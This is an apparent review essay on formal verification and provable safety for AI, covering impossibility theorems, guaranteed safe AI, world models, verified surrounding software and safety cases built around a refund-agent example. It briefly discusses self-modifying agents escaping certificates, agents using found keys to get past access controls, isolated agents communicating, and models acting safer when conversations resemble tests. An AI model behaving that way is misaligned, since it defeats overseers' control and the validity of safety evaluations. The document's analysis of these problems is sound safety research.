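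The stated assumptions of a further theorem in *The Alignment Trap* are too weak to prove its conclusion that the acceptable error rate must fall to zero as AI becomes more capable. The theorem assumes that people tolerate a lower probability of catastrophe as capability grows, and that the probability of catastrophe rises continuously, or stays level, as the error rate rises. Suppose a backup system prevents every catastrophe as long as the AI errs on no more than 1% of inputs. Both assumptions can hold, but an error rate of 1% is acceptable at every level of capability. To prove the theorem, Yao would have to assume that no such backup exists.

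### Systems that rewrite themselves

If an agent can change its own code, a certificate issued before a change may not cover the agent afterward. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system that is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next modification. The reason is the same as for the cart. A system that is safe now might replace itself with a version that does harm if some program P stops.

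Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, and that such systems are narrow, not general. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that someone could verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, though the computation might take far too long.

The refund agent is a problem for this conclusion. If the agent can rewrite all of its own code but the gateway runs on a separate computer that it cannot alter, every future version must obey the $500 limit, and the same proof covers all of them. Gumbau Mezquita would count this as containment, which gives up some generality because there is one thing the agent cannot change. That is true in the theorem's sense of "general", which is much stricter than the ordinary one. The agent can still learn to translate Finnish or prove theorems, and has lost only the power to pay large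 refunds. The main weakness is that the gateway guarantees nothing about what the agent does elsewhere.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that handing the job to a second AI does not help, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be general and so needs its own supervisor. This is right for a supervisor that must judge every modification correctly, but one that may refuse harmless modifications can be much simpler. It could require a proof with each new version, and the program that checks the proof can be less capable than the agent.

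Gumbau Mezquita also considers supervisors with limited evidence, such as those that run a finite set of tests or spend a fixed time on each inspection. If such a supervisor never rejects correct evidence, some sequence of versions will pass every inspection while breaking the rule throughout. This result does not apply to a sound proof checker, which sometimes rejects safe versions.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) announced a related mathematical proof, which extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI, and presented it as support for changing security practice to continuously monitor and update AI systems. The advice is sensible, but a more direct reason for it is that the assumptions behind a proof about a system can stop being true after the system enters service.

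### Building only from proven parts

Melo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned. They propose that developers start with a finite set of operations they have proved aligned, build systems only from those operations, and require every system to stop after finitely many steps.

Requiring programs to always stop does not make their safety decidable. For any program P, we can write a second program that reads a number n, runs P for n steps, and prints "harm" if P has stopped by then and "fine" if it has not. The second program always stops, and it prints "harm" for some n exactly when P stops. Since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program stops, none can decide, for every program that always stops, whether some input leads to harm. Requiring programs to stop makes safety decidable only if the inputs are also limited, and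 then the problem is again the amount of computation needed to check them.

The proven operations contribute more to safety, provided that the proof still holds when they are combined. For example, two carts that each use the controller v = min(2, 0.5d), which is provably safe in front of a still obstacle, can collide with each other. If they start 10 metres apart, facing each other, the distance is 6 metres after one second and 2 metres after two. In the third second, each cart covers half of the remaining distance, and they collide.

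The fix is to choose a property that still holds when the parts are combined. If each cart covers at most 40% of the distance in a second, two carts together cover at most 80%, so some distance always remains. Großmann raises the same difficulty for groups of AI agents, citing work by Shen and colleagues (2026) in which organisations of several agents achieved their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned. Nobody has found a property for these groups that combination preserves in the way it preserves the 40% limit for carts.

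Gumbau Mezquita objects that the proposal by Melo and colleagues covers only one finite system at a time. But if every modification must also use proven operations and approved ways of combining them, the guarantee carries over from each version to the next.

The loss of ability that the proposal would require is more troubling. Training a language model adjusts billions of weights at once, and the operations that use those weights are mostly multiplication and addition. Developers don't build the model from operations whose effects on people they understand, and a proof that multiplication is harmless would provide no information about the model. A developer who followed the proposal strictly would have to give up today's language models or confine the proofs to the software around them.

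### Proofs about a model of the world

*Guaranteed safe AI*, a research programme set out by Dalrymple and colleagues in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), is intended to keep the abilities of trained models. The approach has three components: a world model, which describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification; and a verifier, which provides evidence, ideally a proof, that the AI satisfies the specification in that world model. Tegmark and Omohundro made a similar proposal in 2023, in which powerful AI systems would write the proofs and simple programs would check them.

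The cart's proofs already have this form, with a small world model: "The obstacle moves between 0 and 0.5 metres a second, and only while d is more than 3."

Andrew Dickson doubts that anyone can build world models for the dangers that matter most. Dickson's 2024 critique, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, compares guaranteed safe AI with how structural engineers model physical forces on buildings and bridges. The engineers' calculations are approximations that yield tolerances, while proponents of guaranteed safe AI hope for much stronger guarantees about a much messier subject. To prove that an AI system will not help create a deadly virus, for example, a verifier would seem to need a model of how unfamiliar molecules affect the human body.

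Dickson's argument is convincing when the specification concerns the final outcome, such as "no output contributes to a pandemic". It is weaker when designers specify an earlier step. For example, a machine that makes DNA to order could require a signed approval from a screening service before each job. Proving that the machine never starts without a valid signature requires a model of its software but not of biology. Dickson's doubts still apply in full to whether the screening service recognises every dangerous sequence.

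A world model can also be conservative rather than exact, as long as it still excludes the cases that would break the rule. This works for obstacles, because a top speed rules out many of the positions an obstacle could reach. It works badly for a chatbot, because the model has to cover what the person reading an answer might do next. If it allows every reaction, a disaster could follow any answer, and the certifier must reject them all. If it excludes some reactions, somebody has to justify leaving them out, and no theory of human behaviour is good enough for that.

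Omohundro, commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, agreed with most of its specific points but disagreed with its conclusion, partly over the speed of progress. Omohundro reported that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at a human PhD level by 2026, and thought this would make many safety applications possible. The theorem-proving forecast has held up well, as the AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. But Dickson's main objection still holds, because a better prover can derive more consequences from a world model, but those consequences are no more accurate than the model.

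The *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis*, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), envisions AI that people can trust because it comes with guarantees, in fields that now require human oversight at every step. Half of the programme funds long-term bets on theory and infrastructure for AI-assisted formal methods. The other half funds teams to apply existing methods to important practical problems. Both halves could succeed without anyone proving that a general-purpose model is aligned, because people can instead verify what the AI produces, such as a program or a control system.

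### Proving the software around the model

Ordinary software is also where proofs can most readily help general-purpose AI today. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* recounts a conversation with a researcher whose plan for surviving advanced AI relied heavily on SSH, the standard program for logging in to other computers, and who wanted to be sure SSH wasn't broken. In 2026, supposedly isolated agents communicated with one another, which shows why such software matters. Anthropic argues more generally that AI can now find and exploit bugs so easily that the usual defences against cyberattacks are no longer enough.

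In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the properties that should hold, the specification that describes the system, the implementation that runs, and reality, and points to a substantial gap between each level and the next. Proofs of software correctness connect the implementation to the specification, as *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* stresses, but they don't connect the specification to the world. For example, someone might prove that nobody can log in over SSH without the right key. That theorem would still be true if an agent found the key in an old email and used it to log in.

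*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) views these boundaries more positively, arguing that they give a proof its definite meaning. The paper also says that others must be able to independently inspect any evidence that AI helps produce.

Some researchers want to certify the models themselves. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the abstract of a keynote at the programming languages conference PLDI, argues that formal methods are flexible and fast enough for large models. It describes methods for certifying that a model writes secure code or avoids catastrophic answers in conversation, with stronger guarantees than benchmarks or *red teaming*, in which people try to provoke failures. What a certificate for conversations guarantees depends on which conversations it covers and whether it rests on sampling. A certificate based on sampling, like the one for prompts generated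 from templates, only puts an upper bound on how often the model fails.

### Combining proofs and tests in a safety case

A developer who can prove some properties of a system and only test others can use both proofs and test results in a safety case, the kind of structured argument that Waymo uses for its cars. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists formal verification as one type of evidence for such a case, suitable for showing, for example, that an agent stays within the limits on what it may do alone. Where data are incomplete, experts can estimate how likely a failure is, work through imagined scenarios or forecast new threats. The paper recommends diverse expertise, transparent reasoning and an explicit account of the experts' uncertainty.

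A simple safety case for the refund agent might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway never passes a refund above $500 | Proof | The deployed gateway may differ from the one in the proof |
| Every payment goes through the gateway | Inspection, and attempts to get around it | There may be a route that nobody thought of |
| The agent rarely misstates what a customer is owed | 3,000 randomly chosen test conversations with no errors | Real customers may ask different things |
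| Real conversations are mostly like the tests | Expert judgement | The experts may be mistaken |

Because the agent made no misstatements in the 3,000 test conversations, we can be 95% confident that its misstatement rate is at most 0.1% in conversations like the tests. If the experts judge that at most 1% of real conversations are unlike the tests, the overall limit rises to about 1.1%, since the agent could get all of those wrong. Running twice as many tests would lower it only to about 1.05%. The shop would do better to find out what the unusual 1% contains, or to have a person handle those conversations.

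The proof addresses a different failure, large payments, so it does not affect that number. Because it covers every conversation, including the unusual ones, there is good reason to choose which failures to prove impossible by how much damage they would do. A shop may not survive a million-dollar refund, for example, but it can apologise for a misstated one.

A limit on the failure rate permits more failures the more people use the system. As Großmann points out, rare failures can add up to a substantial risk at large scale. A limit of 1.1% permits 11 misstatements in a thousand conversations and 11 million in a billion, so a safety case that is adequate for one shop may be far from adequate for the company that supplies the model to all its users.

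The tests may also overstate the model's safety. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026) in which models trained on descriptions of safety evaluations refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. If the refund agent is more careful when a conversation looks like a test, the 0.1% limit does not apply to conversations with customers, and the experts' 1% has to cover every conversation in which the difference would matter.
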